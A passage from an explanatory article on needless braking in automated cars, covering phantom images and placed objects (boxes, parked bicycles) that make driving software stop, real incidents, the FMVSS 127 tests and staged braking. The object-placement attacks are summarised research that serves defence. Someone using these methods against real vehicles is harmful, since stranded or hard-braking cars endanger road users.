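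*PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic art, which looks like a real object only from a particular viewpoint. It reports a success rate of over 90% against camera perception, including detectors the attacker had no access to. It also found that the attack could make the information shared between connected cars up to 89% more out of date, but neither this figure nor the success rate measures how often a car brakes.

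Nassi and colleagues used ordinary pictures for these phantoms and didn't optimise them against a network, so the phantoms are appearing attacks but not adversarial patches in the strict sense. The closest evidence for patches comes from Wong and colleagues' simulations, in which optimised patches on the road stopped three driving agents.

### Boxes beside the road

An attacker can also stop a car whose perception is working correctly. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for ordinary objects that make a planner stop or abandon a manoeuvre unnecessarily. They tested three planners from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware.

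Their search tool, PlanFuzz, starts from a rule about what should not change the car's decision. For example, objects entirely outside the lane shouldn't make a car stop if the lane is clear. PlanFuzz moves objects around within that rule and measures how close the planner's code comes to changing its decision. It then alters the most promising arrangements and tries again. It found each flaw in 46 seconds on average, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

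PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. Wan and colleagues blame one flaw on a probable programming bug and the other eight on overly cautious settings or rules.

In one of these, Autoware required 1.2 metres of clearance on each side of the car. A car 2 metres wide therefore needed a gap of 4.4 metres, but a narrow city lane is 2.7 metres wide. Two cardboard boxes could block the lane while each stood more than 80 centimetres outside it. In the simulator, the car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers checked the code and confirmed that the car would never move.

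They also drove a real car past a box and a rubbish bin beside a lane marked out in a car park, then ran Autoware on the recorded sensor data. Autoware detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. This shows that real sensor data can trigger the flaw, but the car never stopped by itself because a person was driving.

At a junction with stop signs in every direction, Apollo waited for vehicles that had arrived first. It counted any bicycle within 5 metres of the centre of a lane as a vehicle, even if the bicycle was parked. Two parked bicycles kept the car waiting forever at an otherwise empty junction, despite time limits meant to prevent this. In another test, a car following closely behind stopped Apollo from changing into an empty lane.

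Image filters and sensor cross-checks can't prevent these failures, because the boxes and bicycles are real and the software locates them correctly, so the planner has to change. Wan and colleagues suggest a fix for the probable bug, but warn that simply reducing the other safety margins could cause collisions. They propose margins that depend on speed, or software that recognises suspicious arrangements of objects. If a car could slow to walking pace and accept 0.3 metres of clearance on each side, it would need a gap of only 2.6 metres and could pass the boxes. They left these repairs to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how much they would reduce safety.

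The study tested open-source software from 2022 or earlier, and production planners may behave differently. Still, it filled a gap, since none of the 53 papers in Shen and colleagues' survey from the same year had examined planning. A few covered attacks meant to leave a car stuck in traffic, but these worked by fooling its perception with a false obstacle or a permanent red light.

### Needless braking on real roads

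Wan and colleagues describe a similar case, a video in which a Waymo car was stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. Other drivers had to use the oncoming lane to get past. The car requested help from remote operators twice, but this made the problem worse, and a road crew eventually had to come. The display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspect the planner was at fault, although there is no official explanation.

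NHTSA began investigating false automatic braking in some Freightliner lorries in May 2023, and the investigation was still open in November 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade-press article from that month. The article says the regulator had 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle, and that some of the lorries came to a complete stop in their lane. We can't calculate a rate from these complaints without knowing the number of lorries and the distance they drove, and many drivers may not have reported false braking.

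In comments to regulators, lorry drivers have blamed false braking on shadows from bridges and on guardrails along curves. *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an opinion article in Land Line, argues against a mandate for lorries. It cites a driver who said that a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway made the lorry jackknife and nearly hit the median.

These reports show that needless braking and stopping happen without any attacker and can have serious consequences. None of them describes a patch attack. An earlier paper on phantoms, also called *Phantom of the ADAS*, stated in its 2020 abstract that nobody had yet encountered attacks on driver-assistance systems in the wild.

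### How the US standard tests for false braking

NHTSA's AEB rule created a standard, FMVSS 127, that includes two tests for false braking. In the first, the car drives towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those that cover trenches at roadworks. Such a plate can reflect radar strongly even though a car can safely drive over it. In the second, the car passes between two vehicles that are outside its path, according to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a page by the test equipment maker 4activeSystems.

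These tests can catch two known causes of false braking, but they reveal little about how often a car will brake falsely in traffic. To show with 95% confidence that false stops occur less than once per 50,000 km, engineers would need about 150,000 km of driving without a false stop. In its rule, NHTSA discusses requiring manufacturers to store data as an alternative to the tests. Data from cars on the road could be used to estimate the rate much better.

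The rest of the standard encourages earlier braking. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. Manufacturers' earlier voluntary commitment covered speeds only up to about 25 mph. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared for a stationary vehicle has to start 0.7 seconds before it would otherwise hit at 25 mph, but 1.7 seconds before at 62 mph. The software therefore has to decide a second earlier, when the driver might still steer around the vehicle and a harmless outcome is still quite likely.

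Carmakers have made this a central objection. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case is still pending. The group's head said cars would behave unpredictably and erratically unless the standard changed substantially, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report.

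On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal isn't final, so the 2029 deadline still applies. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that preliminary tests of 2025 models showed problems avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asks for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026), called the delay unnecessary and said it would put road users at further risk.

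### Braking in stages

A car can respond to a possible obstacle by slowing gently, rather than ignoring it or braking fully. At 30 mph, slowing at 1 metre per second squared for one second reduces the car's later braking distance from 15 to 12.8 metres. If there turns out to be no obstacle, the driver behind will hardly notice. Gentle slowing has a much smaller F in the threshold formula than an emergency stop, so the car can start it on much weaker evidence.

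Checking with a second sensor can reduce false stops even more. Suppose the invented fleet uses the lower threshold but brakes only if a second sensor agrees. If that sensor misses 5% of real obstacles and confirms 1% of false ones, false stops fall from 300,000 to 3,000, and the fleet still catches about 13,500 emergencies. Raising the threshold instead would cause more false stops and catch fewer emergencies. However, the calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, and requiring agreement leaves the car open to hiding attacks.

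A car could avoid this weakness by letting the second sensor delay hard braking but not prevent it. If a car is travelling at 30 mph and its camera reports a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, it has 25 metres, or almost two seconds, before it must brake hard. It can slow gently while the LiDAR checks the same place. If the LiDAR clearly measures empty road where the pedestrian should be, the car continues. If the LiDAR result is unclear, the car brakes hard at 15 metres on the camera's evidence alone, long after a brief phantom would have disappeared.

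This works less well for a stop sign printed on a bus, because the LiDAR detects a solid surface. It also doesn't help when a child runs out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. The car has no time to slow gently or wait for a second sensor, so it has to brake on whatever evidence it has.
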